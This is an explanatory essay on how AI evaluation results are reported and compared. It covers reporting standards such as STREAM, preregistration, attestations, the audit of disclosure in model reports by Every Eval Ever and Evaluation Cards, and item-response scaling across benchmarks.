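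| What would have changed the conclusion | 0 | A score under 40% would have ruled out expert-level skill, as we told a government institute before the run | 1 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | | **9.5** |

The better report loses half a point because it leaves out the temperature and the token limit. It also undermines the bad report's conclusion. With 80 questions and 12 experts, a five-point gap is too small to show that the model is worse than experts, and the score is well above the level that would have ruled out expert skill.

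Both reports describe the same run, so the nine-point difference in their grades comes entirely from what they disclose. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation behind it is highly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. For some criteria, a developer can get full credit by explaining why it didn't do something, such as check its model grader or test under other conditions. A developer with a poor test and a candid report could therefore outscore one with an excellent test and a careless report. That is reasonable for a standard about transparency, but readers could easily mistake a league table of STREAM grades for a ranking of safety work.

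Two reports can also get full marks under STREAM and not be comparable, because their uncertainty intervals may cover different kinds of variation. In STREAM's sample entries, an invented model averages 47.3% with a standard deviation of 8.2 points, and a 95% interval based on ten runs goes from 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs alone would give almost exactly that width (1.96 × 8.2/√10, or about 5 points each way), so the interval seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which extra runs cannot reduce. STREAM requires developers to report an interval and the number of runs, but not to say which kind of variation the interval covers.

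### What the other lists require

NIST released its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Among other things, NIST asked readers which practices were already established and which were still emerging. The international network's guidance of July 2026 still cited this initial draft.

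That guidance builds on NIST's but is for third-party evaluators, and it does not cover how to interpret results. Even these closely related documents differ in terminology, with NAAIMES using "capability elicitation" where NIST uses "performance optimisation". The NAAIMES guidance also omits most of the problems specific to testing agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to give agents particular attention in its next documents.

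*What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED, Canada's government department for innovation and industry) is a shorter list written by Canada's AI Safety Institute for all kinds of evaluators. It covers the purpose of the test, the method, the system and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

EvalCards, the template by Dhar and colleagues, is meant to be quick to write and read. It has a row for each benchmark. Dhar and colleagues also want developers to publish a procedure for disputing results, with a named team and deadlines for replies. The card's layout can mislead readers because each score goes in a column for either "zero-shot" prompting (no solved examples) or "alternative prompting". When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't find out how Google had prompted the model, so they put all the scores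 under "alternative prompting". A reader who saw only the card would think Google had used a method other than zero-shot. A third column for "not reported" would solve this.

The table compares the four lists.

| Information | STREAM | EvalCards | NAAIMES | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Metric or scoring method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
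| Model version | Yes | In the card's title | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards in place | Yes | No | Yes | Not by name |
| Number of items | Yes | No | Only advice on choosing it | Not by name |
| Human baseline | Yes, or a reason for its absence | No | Depends on the purpose | No |
| Languages tested | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluator's ties to the developer | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
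| Effect on the developer's decisions | Yes | No | No | No |
| How to dispute a result | No | Yes | No | No |

All four lists cover the capability, the metric, the prompting and the model. These details identify a result but often aren't enough to compare it with another. Without the number of items or a measure of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether a four-point gap between two models is larger than chance would produce.

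None of the lists requires evaluators to publish per-item results, which readers need for a paired comparison of two models. NAAIMES does tell evaluators to keep their full logs, which would contain those results.

Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025 to record the circumstances of an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of these circumstances, including the computing resources and data available to the evaluators and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. CAISI has published a template for evaluation reports, which ISED cites as an example of a format it expects to become more common.

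UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes templates as an effective way to make evaluations transparent and repeatable, but reports that governments haven't agreed on how flexible they should be. ISED worries that a rigid format could encourage gaming or limit innovation. A sensible compromise would be to fix a few fields that evaluators can fill in for almost every test, such as the four that the lists share, the number of items and the uncertainty, and leave the rest open.

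AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) announced Evals-consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practices among people from government, universities and industry. It uses the Delphi method, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. A two-round Delphi study from June 2026, probably part of the same initiative, reached consensus among its 121 participants on 27 of 32 practices. Such agreement is useful to anyone writing a template, but people can endorse a practice without following it.

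### Registering a plan before the run

A report written after an evaluation can be complete and still mislead, because the evaluator may have chosen the analysis with the most attractive result. Preregistration means recording the plan before collecting the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that medicine and psychology have used it for years, and that preregistered studies in the behavioural sciences tend to find smaller effects and more null results.

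Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, turn the idea into a protocol with six phases. Suppose a tutoring company wants to use the invented science test to choose between two models. It would go through the phases as follows:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The company writes down why it is testing, what it will estimate (each model's share of correct answers), how precise the estimate must be, and what staff, money and access it has.
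2. **Evaluation design.** It looks at existing tests, explains why it chose this one, and decides how to analyse the results, for example with a paired comparison of the two models.
3. **Project plan.** It drafts a timetable and a budget, asks for comments, and submits the whole plan to a repository that stamps it with the date. This is the preregistration, which can be public or private.
4. **Data collection.** It runs a pilot, fixes any problems, records the changes, and then runs the full test and cleans the data.
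5. **Data analysis.** It looks for unexpected patterns, does the planned analysis, and checks its assumptions and any strange results.
6. **Conclusions and review.** It draws its conclusions, decides what to do next, and files a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

The company may change its plan as long as it discloses the changes. Suppose the two models tie overall, but one does better on items that require unit conversion. If the company had planned that comparison, the difference would be reasonable evidence. If it found the difference after checking 20 categories of question at the 5% level, it should have expected about one false difference by chance. Readers need the registered plan as well as the final report to tell these situations apart.

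The main weakness of preregistration is that AI tests are quick and cheap to run, so an evaluator could run one in private, see the result, and then "preregister" a plan that fits it. PREP-Eval proposes outside review as a defence, because reviewers may ask for changes that would make the secret results useless. Timing is another defence. NAAIMES defines preregistration as approving the experiments and a draft report before starting to set up the model. An outside evaluator who doesn't yet have access to the model can't have seen the results, but the date on a developer's plan proves much less because the developer has had access all along.

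Vaccaro ran a simulation to show how much freedom a researcher can have. It used 2,430 versions of the same experiment to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the models seemed to show strong anchoring, none, or the opposite. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their test sets and metrics are fixed. This is true of a standard multiple-choice test, but much less so of an agent test in which the evaluator chooses the scaffold, tools and budget.

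Prompts are awkward to register because evaluators usually improve them by trial and error. Vaccaro's template requires the exact prompts and the number of versions the researcher tried beforehand. PREP-Eval schedules pilots after registration and relies on evaluators to record what they changed. For tests that involve a lot of elicitation, it might be better to register the procedure for finding a prompt: which items the evaluator will use for tuning, how many prompts it will try, and how it will choose among them. Readers could then check that the evaluator followed the procedure.

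For full credit, STREAM requires a developer to state whether it registered its interpretation in advance, so an honest "no" seems to be enough.

### Dangerous questions, attack methods and secret tests

ISED recommends as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for three kinds of material:

- **Dangerous test questions.** A dataset about weapons or cyberattacks may contain the very information that evaluators want to keep from attackers. They can instead describe how they built and checked it, perhaps with some synthetic examples.
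- **Methods of attack.** A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would be a set of instructions for anyone who wanted to do the same.
- **Test sets that developers could train on.** ISED wants evaluators to keep a large proportion of the items private, but evaluators still disagree about how much.

It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer of the system. What each audience should see depends on what it would do with the information, rather than on a ranking by trust in which each group sees everything the one below it sees. If testers find a prompt that defeats Model K's safeguards, its developer needs the prompt to fix the problem. But the developer shouldn't see the secret test questions, because it could train on them or use them to generate similar ones. It might be reasonable for a government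 institute to see both the prompt and the questions, and for the public to see neither.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, has a similar arrangement. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while company boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version.

STREAM also allows secrecy for commercial reasons, because McCaslin and colleagues don't want to force developers to reveal proprietary methods. ISED's list of exceptions doesn't mention commercial secrets. STREAM's commercial exception is more open to abuse, since a developer could describe almost any detail of its scaffold as proprietary. Developers should at least give a reason for each omission, so that readers can tell whether a detail was withheld because it is dangerous or because it is commercially valuable.

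### Whether an attestation can replace the details

Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its report and still get credit if it shares them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. This statement, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attestation, could cover, for example, whether the developer's elicitation was rigorous.

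An attestation can make a single result more trustworthy if the reviewer is competent and independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists safeguards for independence: auditors should disclose their financial relationships, companies should not be able to shop for a favourable auditor, and people who move between auditing and industry should have to wait before starting their new jobs.

Results are harder to compare when developers withhold their elicitation methods, even if reviewers attest that the work was thorough. Suppose developers X and Y use the same 80 questions, their models score 61% and 71%, and a different reviewer vouches for each secret method. Readers can be fairly confident that neither developer was careless. But X may have allowed 16,000 tokens per answer and one attempt, while Y allowed 64,000 tokens and kept the best of five attempts. Both reviewers could be right, and the ten-point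 gap might still come entirely from these differences in method.

One of STREAM's sample tables, which uses made-up numbers, illustrates the problem. A model averages 52.6% with extra scaffolding, and 63.7% when it also has a larger budget and keeps the best of five answers. A reader of the table can't tell how much of the 11-point rise comes from the budget and how much from the selection, because both changed at once. A reader given only an attestation wouldn't know that either had changed.

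There are two ways to make attestation more useful for comparison. The first is for one reviewer to examine both runs and report how they differ. A statement for X and Y might read:

> We saw the full prompts, settings and logs for both runs. The questions, the grader and the tools were the same. Y's model had four times as many tokens per answer and was scored on the best of five attempts, while X's model had one attempt. We do not think the two scores show which model is more capable. Neither company paid us for this review.

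This would require permission from both companies, which competitors may be reluctant to give.

The second way is to withhold less. Developers could publish the number of attempts, the token limit, the number of items and the choice of grader, and reserve attestation for the rest. These details rarely help an attacker, and readers need them most when comparing scores. The dangerous part of an elicitation method is usually its content, such as the wording of an attack. If a developer offered an attestation in place of a token limit, I would take that as a sign that it was protecting something other than public safety.

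### What laws and codes require

Most of these lists are voluntary, and many promises to publish results come from developers' own safety policies. These promises vary in how much they commit a company to publish. McCaslin and colleagues quote a 2025 OpenAI policy that commits the company to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations for each category of risk it tracks, and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic's policy of the same year promised to release "key information", which lets the company decide what is important.

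In their survey of regulation for PREP-Eval, Carro and colleagues note that a national standards committee in China has published safety assessment requirements for companies that develop generative AI. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models that could cause large-scale harm.

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must conduct state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires them to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility in these evaluations, a requirement that NAAIMES still cited as current in July 2026. Internal validity means the score reflects what happened in the test rather than a faulty grader or leaked answers.

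Appendix 3 therefore sets requirements for the quality of an evaluation, which STREAM deliberately does not, so the same test can do well under one and badly under the other. If an agent can open the file that contains the answers, and the developer describes this flaw fully in its model report, the developer could get full marks under STREAM, but the evaluation would fail the requirement for internal validity. Conversely, a sound evaluation with a two-sentence report might have all three properties, but nobody outside the company could tell.

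## What published results disclose in practice

People outside a company can judge an evaluation only from what has been published about it. Some researchers have read a few dozen documents closely and graded them by hand. Others have used software to collect hundreds of thousands of results and count the blank fields. The two methods have different weaknesses, and with the second it is easy to read too much into a blank field.

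### Grading by hand

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 benchmarks with 46 good practices. It found that most of the designers had not reported the statistical significance of their results or made them easy to replicate. The larger review by Bean and colleagues also found little use of statistical tests, which suggests that this was typical of the period.

Those findings are about benchmark builders. The best evidence about developers comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* grades OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM reporting standard. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the grades show what developers chose to disclose without it.

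| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met on one test | 11 of 20 (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 23 (LAB-Bench) | 5 of 19 (virology test) |
| Human scores on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Sample question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Results that would have changed the conclusions | No | No, but it gave thresholds for individual tests | No |

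Quality also varied within a single report. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 criteria for ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The denominators vary because some criteria don't apply to every test.

Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 applicable criteria had at least one report that met them at least partly, and eight of those had at least one that met them fully. A developer that had copied the best entry for each criterion would therefore have done much better than any of the three did. No report even partly met the remaining seven criteria, which include the last three rows of the table.

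Two of the omissions changed how a reader would see the results. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (One of the six comparisons is unfair to the experts, as a note under the chart acknowledges, because they took a harder version of the virology test.)

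OpenAI's report gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on the virology test, using a version in which the model picks one correct option. After the report came out, SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommended a version in which the model has to find every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, but it would have helped to add that the easier format might hide differences between strong models.

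The missing sample questions are the hardest omission to defend. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, and without an example readers can't tell whether they test simple facts or planning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, also asks for one example per benchmark, with any hazardous details removed, in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

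This kind of grading involves judgement. For most tests, two analysts graded separately and then resolved disagreements with the third, in a few cases by majority vote. Only one analyst did the first pass on the Gemini report. The analysts sent their grades to the companies for comment but did not publish how often they had agreed with each other.

Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, and other companies had published less or nothing. Practice across the industry in spring 2025 was therefore probably worse than the table suggests. It may well have improved since, as Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. They called for later releases to be graded in the same way, but no STREAM grading of a 2026 model report seems to be in wide circulation, so the table shouldn't be taken to describe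 current reports.

### One format for results from many sources

People publish too many results to grade by hand. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, has tried to automate part of the grading. It first put results into one format, which Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Every Eval Ever*. Each record covers one run of one model and may contain several scores.

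| Part of the record | What it holds | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether it came from a document or directly from a run | Yes |
| Model | Name, developer, and the service or local software that ran it | Yes, but the service is optional |
| Harness | Name and version | Yes, but "unknown" is allowed |
| Results | Benchmark, dataset, metric, score and any measure of uncertainty | Yes, except the uncertainty |
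| Settings | Temperature, token limit, prompt template, tools and agent limits | No |
| Individual items | Prompt, reply, reference answer, score, tokens used and time taken | No |

The results part also records whether a lower score is better. A score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic language but poor on a coding test, and software that combines thousands of results cannot interpret the scores correctly without this record.

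Batzner and colleagues made the settings optional because requiring them would have excluded most existing results. They also keep conflicting results, such as LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores, and label each with its harness's name. The maintainers don't decide which of two valid runs is correct, and they never edit an accepted record. A correction is a new record that points back to the old one.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, can be calculated per token or per word. For the same predictions, Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The records use separate metric names for the two, which keeps readers from comparing them by accident. They also show scaffolds and costs together. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with Claude Code and 42.2% with the CORE-Agent scaffold. The older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% against 42.2% with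 Claude Code. Claude Code was cheaper for both models.

The optional file of individual items may be the most useful part, since it makes paired comparisons possible. Batzner and colleagues used it to compare published results for three models on 14 benchmarks in Stanford's HELM package with their own reruns, and found problems that the averages alone would not have revealed. On one benchmark, the published replies from a Pythia model were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced real but mostly wrong answers. On another, the two runs used different questions because a change in the data software had reordered the rows from which HELM picks its sample.

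By May 2026 the collection held about 230,000 runs of 22,235 models. The runs had arrived in 31 formats. Software does most of the conversion, with converters for the logs of HELM, the Language Model Evaluation Harness and Inspect (the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software), and for more than a dozen public leaderboards.

Most of the runs come from a few large sources, which affects any statement about what evaluators usually disclose. About 71% list alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, as the source organisation. Fewer than 2% of runs identify the service that ran the model, but this figure mostly reflects the biggest sources. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, the average share is 27%.

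### Tracing a score

Evaluation Cards, the coalition's second project, builds on these records. Reuel and colleagues place every score on a path with five levels. The path below is for the statement that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
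| Benchmark | One dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

Someone who finds a different score for GPT-5 "on MATH" can now check whether it has the same path, but scores with the same path can still differ. Elsewhere in the same paper, Artificial Analysis's MATH-500 score for GPT-5 is 98.9%, not 99.4%. Different reasoning settings might explain the difference. None of the five levels covers settings, which are in the run record if they were recorded at all.

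The software also has to match different names for the same thing. Among the 25 most tested models in Every Eval Ever, "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate entries with about 600 runs each. Reuel and colleagues checked random samples of 200 names of each type by hand and found that the matching was correct for 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. The software is designed to treat quantised copies of a model as the original. This makes searching easier but hides a difference that can affect scores.

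In one of the paper's own examples, the matching goes slightly wrong. The model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 0.8434 on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, but the software attaches a description of GPQA as a set of 448 questions, the size of the full benchmark. The score must come from the 198-question set, because 0.8434 is 167 out of 198 and no whole number out of 448 gives the same figure, but few readers would do that calculation.

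### Four signals and what they found

Evaluation Cards then computes four "signals" for the collected results. The table gives the definitions from the paper of June 2026.

| Signal | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | Flag the result if the temperature or token limit is missing, or, for agents, the harness, plan or limits |
| Completeness | How well documented is the benchmark? | Average over 28 fields, with part marks for some |
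| Provenance | Who reported the result? | Label it as the developer's, a third party's or a collaboration |
| Comparability | Do reports of the same score agree? | Flag a gap of more than 5% of the metric's range |

There are no grades or pass marks. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers might otherwise present good documentation as evidence of a good test.

They applied the signals to 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Each headline figure has a different denominator.

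| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| At least one basic reproducibility field is missing | 96.5% (48,698) | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark path and metric |
| Completeness of the median benchmark | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks |
| Only one party reports a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Parties disagree, counted by pair | 7.2% | About 900 pairs with more than one party |
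| Parties disagree, counted by metric | 51.9% (94) | 181 groups of scores from several organisations |

The token limit was missing from 95.6% of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For agents, the plan and the limits were always missing. Results reported only by the developer were more common on agent benchmarks (15.1%) than on safety benchmarks (0.8%), which is unfortunate because agents' scores depend heavily on the scaffold and budget.

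### What a blank field means

Reuel and colleagues conclude that nearly all results lack the information needed to rerun the evaluation, and that developers' own reports are the worst in this respect. On the EvalEval Coalition's project website, *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* calls every absent field "a claim not made", and *Quickstart* calls an undisclosed detail a claim "deliberately not made".

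The evidence doesn't show that evaluators omit details deliberately. A blank field is a failure to disclose only if the evaluator never published the detail. A field can also be blank because the evaluator published the detail somewhere the software didn't look, or because the format used to record the score had no place for it.

The paper contains a likely example of details lost during collection. Its record of GPT-4o's results on a HELM leaderboard lists both the harness version and the service that ran the model as "unknown". This record came from the leaderboard's summary file. HELM also produces detailed run files, and the Every Eval Ever converter for those files reads the temperature and token limit from them. The same evaluation could therefore look well or badly documented depending on which file a contributor collected. Leaderboard converters also lose details. The one for ARC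 Prize, for instance, keeps scores and costs but omits much of what ARC Prize publishes about its setups.

The comparison between developers and third parties is also less reliable than it looks. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both, third parties' records had 16.6% of the basic fields and developers' records had 0.0%. Developers do publish less than they should, but Reed and colleagues found that many model reports give some basic information about elicitation. The zero therefore seems more likely to come from a limit of the collection method than from developers disclosing nothing in all 180 cases.

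Reuel and colleagues say that their findings describe the public record, not the evaluations behind it. They also say that their collection is incomplete and that the results they missed probably differ from those they have. They checked the accuracy of names, but not whether information missing from their collection was also missing from the original documents. One way to check would be to draw 200 results at random from those flagged as not disclosing temperature and look up each source. If 60 of the sources reported the temperature, the true rate of non-disclosure would be well below the published one.

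Until then, the 96.5% figure is good evidence that people who rely on common databases can't rerun most results from the information in them, but much weaker evidence about what evaluators disclose.

The definition of the signal also matters. The original test required a temperature even when the harness scored results by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, which involves no sampling. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* now lists eight setup items, including the reasoning budget, the harness version and the number of attempts, and applies each only where it is relevant. Under these rules, 78% of 134,652 combinations omit at least one relevant item, according to the Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. Both the definition and the collection have changed since June, so this figure is not evidence that reporting has improved.

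The new rules can also inadvertently penalize evaluators for disclosing more, because the software skips the items that apply only to agents when nothing in a record shows whether the run involved one. Suppose two evaluators run the same agent test and both disclose the temperature, token limit, harness, version and test set. One also names the scaffold but omits the number of attempts, so the software flags the record. The other never mentions a scaffold and passes. Treating "not stated" as a gap for any benchmark known to involve agents would be fairer to the first evaluator.

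When a log from the Language Model Evaluation Harness has no numerical score for an item, the converter records a score of zero and marks the answer as incorrect. Anyone who recalculates an average from the converted file will count missing data as failures.

The median completeness was only 10.7% because most benchmarks had no description. The descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a system that uses a language model to write them from papers and online repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median equals 3 of 28 fields, which is roughly what a benchmark gets when it has scores but no description. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the others 11%.

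The median therefore mostly shows that the software had not yet described two-thirds of the benchmarks. It reveals very little about how well the designers documented them. Many of the 424 without a description presumably have a paper that explains what they measure. The opposite error is also possible, because Auto-BenchmarkCards checks its descriptions for accuracy but not for important omissions.

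### Two counts of disagreement

The paper describes the 7.2% and the 51.9% as equivalent ways to count disagreement and doesn't explain why they differ so much. The difference may come from their denominators.

About 900 pairs of model and benchmark had results from more than one party, and 7.2% of those is about 65 pairs. The other count is by individual metric, and covers 181 groups in which several organisations had reported a score on the same metric. Those groups can come from at most 181 pairs, so if both counts cover the same data, at least 700 of the 900 pairs had no shared metric to compare. The 7.2% figure includes all of them as if the parties had agreed.

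Different metric names are one possible reason that two organisations' results for the same model and benchmark have no common metric. HELM calls its MMLU-Pro metric "COT correct", for answers that follow step-by-step reasoning, and Evaluation Cards keeps this separate from plain accuracy. If another organisation reports the same model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, its score and HELM's therefore have no metric in common.

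The 51.9% is the better measure of how often two organisations disagree when their scores can be compared. But it comes from only 181 groups, and people may be more likely to rerun a result that looks suspicious. In the website's larger collection, the figure is now 21%.

Both counts depend on the 5% threshold, which is the same for tests of every size. Suppose two organisations each run a model once on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with identical settings, and the model has an independent 80% chance on each question. Their scores will differ by more than five points about 23% of the time. This figure is lower if the model always solves some questions and always fails others. On a test with 12,000 questions, a three-point gap between scores near 60% would be almost five standard errors, but the software would not flag it.

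Reuel and colleagues currently use a 5% threshold throughout their rules. They admit in their table of signals that it ignores sampling variance, and they mention separate thresholds for each metric as a possible extension. A threshold based on the number of items would be a better fix, because accuracy on 198 questions is much noisier than accuracy on 12,000.

A flag can also come from a mistaken match. In the paper's most striking case, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro for a model called Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different members of it.

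The flags are still useful. GPT-5's MMLU-Pro and MATH-500 scores are scattered over several websites, and most people would never notice that three organisations report MATH-500 scores for the model ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The flag gives them a reason to check the settings before quoting any of these scores.

### Who uses the frameworks

Most leading developers publish model cards or documents with a similar name. There is much less evidence of outside use for the newer frameworks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used STREAM to grade model reports, but all three are co-authors of it. Several other schemes, such as Eval Factsheets, have published examples filled in only by their own designers.

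Every Eval Ever is harder to classify because its users tend to become its authors. Many people have contributed data, and the project offers co-authorship for substantial contributions. Batzner and colleagues report that a study of when benchmarks stop being useful has already used their data, but several of them also worked on that study.

The 230,000 runs show how much the coalition and its contributors have collected, but they don't measure adoption either. A converter can read a leaderboard whose operators haven't agreed to use the format and may not know it exists.

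The most promising way to get the Every Eval Ever format used more widely is through Hugging Face, where many developers already publish their models. Its Community Evals feature, which was still in beta in February 2026 according to InfoQ (2026), keeps scores in files alongside each model and makes them available to other software. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can send their records there, and that each score then links back to the full record. Hugging Face is one of the coalition's hosts, so this is not independent adoption, but it could introduce the format to people who have never heard of the coalition.

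Reuel and colleagues argue that forms filled in by hand have failed to spread because they duplicate work. A developer that has already written a long model report has little reason to enter the same facts in someone else's template, especially when no one requires it and competitors don't do it. The explanation is plausible, but the paper has no data of its own on uptake. Its only direct evidence is that two fields in Evaluation Cards, one for a link to a preregistered plan and one for whether anyone still maintains the benchmark, were blank for all 635 benchmarks. The maintenance field relies on people volunteering the information. Because the tool was new, the blanks are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the argument.

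Extracting records with software avoids the duplication and doesn't require anyone's consent, which largely explains why there are hundreds of thousands of extracted records. However, software can copy only what someone has already written down. A converter can find a token limit in a log, but it can't work out what a benchmark was meant to measure if the designers never decided. A short form is still necessary for questions like that.

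Settings, by contrast, are already in the harness when it runs the test. Inspect logs an agent's plan, tools, limits and sandbox, and the Every Eval Ever converter can read all of these, so an evaluator who ran an agent test in Inspect and released the log would fill in the relevant fields without completing a form. But in June 2026, no agent result in the Evaluation Cards collection included the agent's plan or limits.

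## Placing results from different evaluations on one scale

Even complete records don't allow a direct comparison between two systems that took different tests. If one model scores 70% on the invented science test and another scores 50% on a harder physics test, a reader with every log and setting still has to work out how much harder the physics test is.

### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, one of the theories of capability that Jo and Wilson compared, gives test-takers and items positions on the same scale. The chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly is:

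P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success, P, is 50%. The slope, a, controls how sharply P rises as ability passes difficulty.

Suppose a = 1 for every item, all the science items have difficulty 0, and all the physics items have difficulty 1.5. Rearranging the formula gives θ = b + ln(P/(1 − P)). Model T, with 70% on the science test, has an ability of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Model U, with 50% on the physics test, has an ability of 1.5. U is therefore the more capable model despite its lower score. The formula also predicts how each model would score on the test it hasn't taken, with U getting about 82% on the science test and T about 34% on the physics test.

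This comparison depends on knowing that the physics items have difficulty 1.5. U's score shows only that its ability equals the difficulty of its test. If that difficulty were 0.5, U's ability would also be 0.5, and T would be ahead. Adding more physics questions wouldn't help, because nothing links the two scales.

To place a science test and a physics test on one scale, the evaluator needs items that appear in both tests or a model that took both. Suppose Model V scores 73% on the science test and 38% on the physics test. Its science score implies an ability of 1.0. For a model of that ability to score 38%, the physics items must have a difficulty of 1.5.

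A comparison that relies on one linking model is imprecise, though. If each test has 100 items, U's lead over T is 0.65, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.5. The evaluator would need more items or more linking models to be sure which model was better.

The link also works only if V was the same system both times. Suppose V had a calculator for the physics test only and scored 55% instead of 38%. The formula has no term for calculators, so the higher score lowers the physics test's estimated difficulty to 0.8. U's estimated ability then falls to 0.8, just below T's, although neither U nor T has changed.

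### Stitching benchmarks together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply almost the same formula to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Item response theory needs the result for each item, which evaluators often don't publish, but this version needs only the average score.

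The researchers took 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks from Epoch AI's collection. They dropped any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because models tested on many benchmarks are what link the benchmarks to one another. They then used software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together, which usually took seconds.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has a capability of 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2,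 the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale in different units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Ho and colleagues tested the method by cross-validation, hiding some of the data, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting what was hidden. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about ten percentage points. This is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank models of similar ability. The method also can't predict scores on a new benchmark until some models have taken it, because it needs their scores to estimate the benchmark's difficulty.

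Several differences in setup disappear into the capability numbers:

- Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but the scores from outside sources often used different scaffolds for different models.
- When a model had scores from several settings, the researchers kept the highest. A model that people have tested in five ways therefore has an advantage over one tested once.
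- The curve falls to 0%, although random guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%.
- Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the answers were the same.

Ho and colleagues left out scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, which should remove the worst distortions. They also refitted the scale 100 times, each time leaving out a random set of benchmarks. They estimated that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, and 95% of the refits gave between 0.43 and 0.64. The general trend is therefore fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, though individual models may still be misplaced on the scale.

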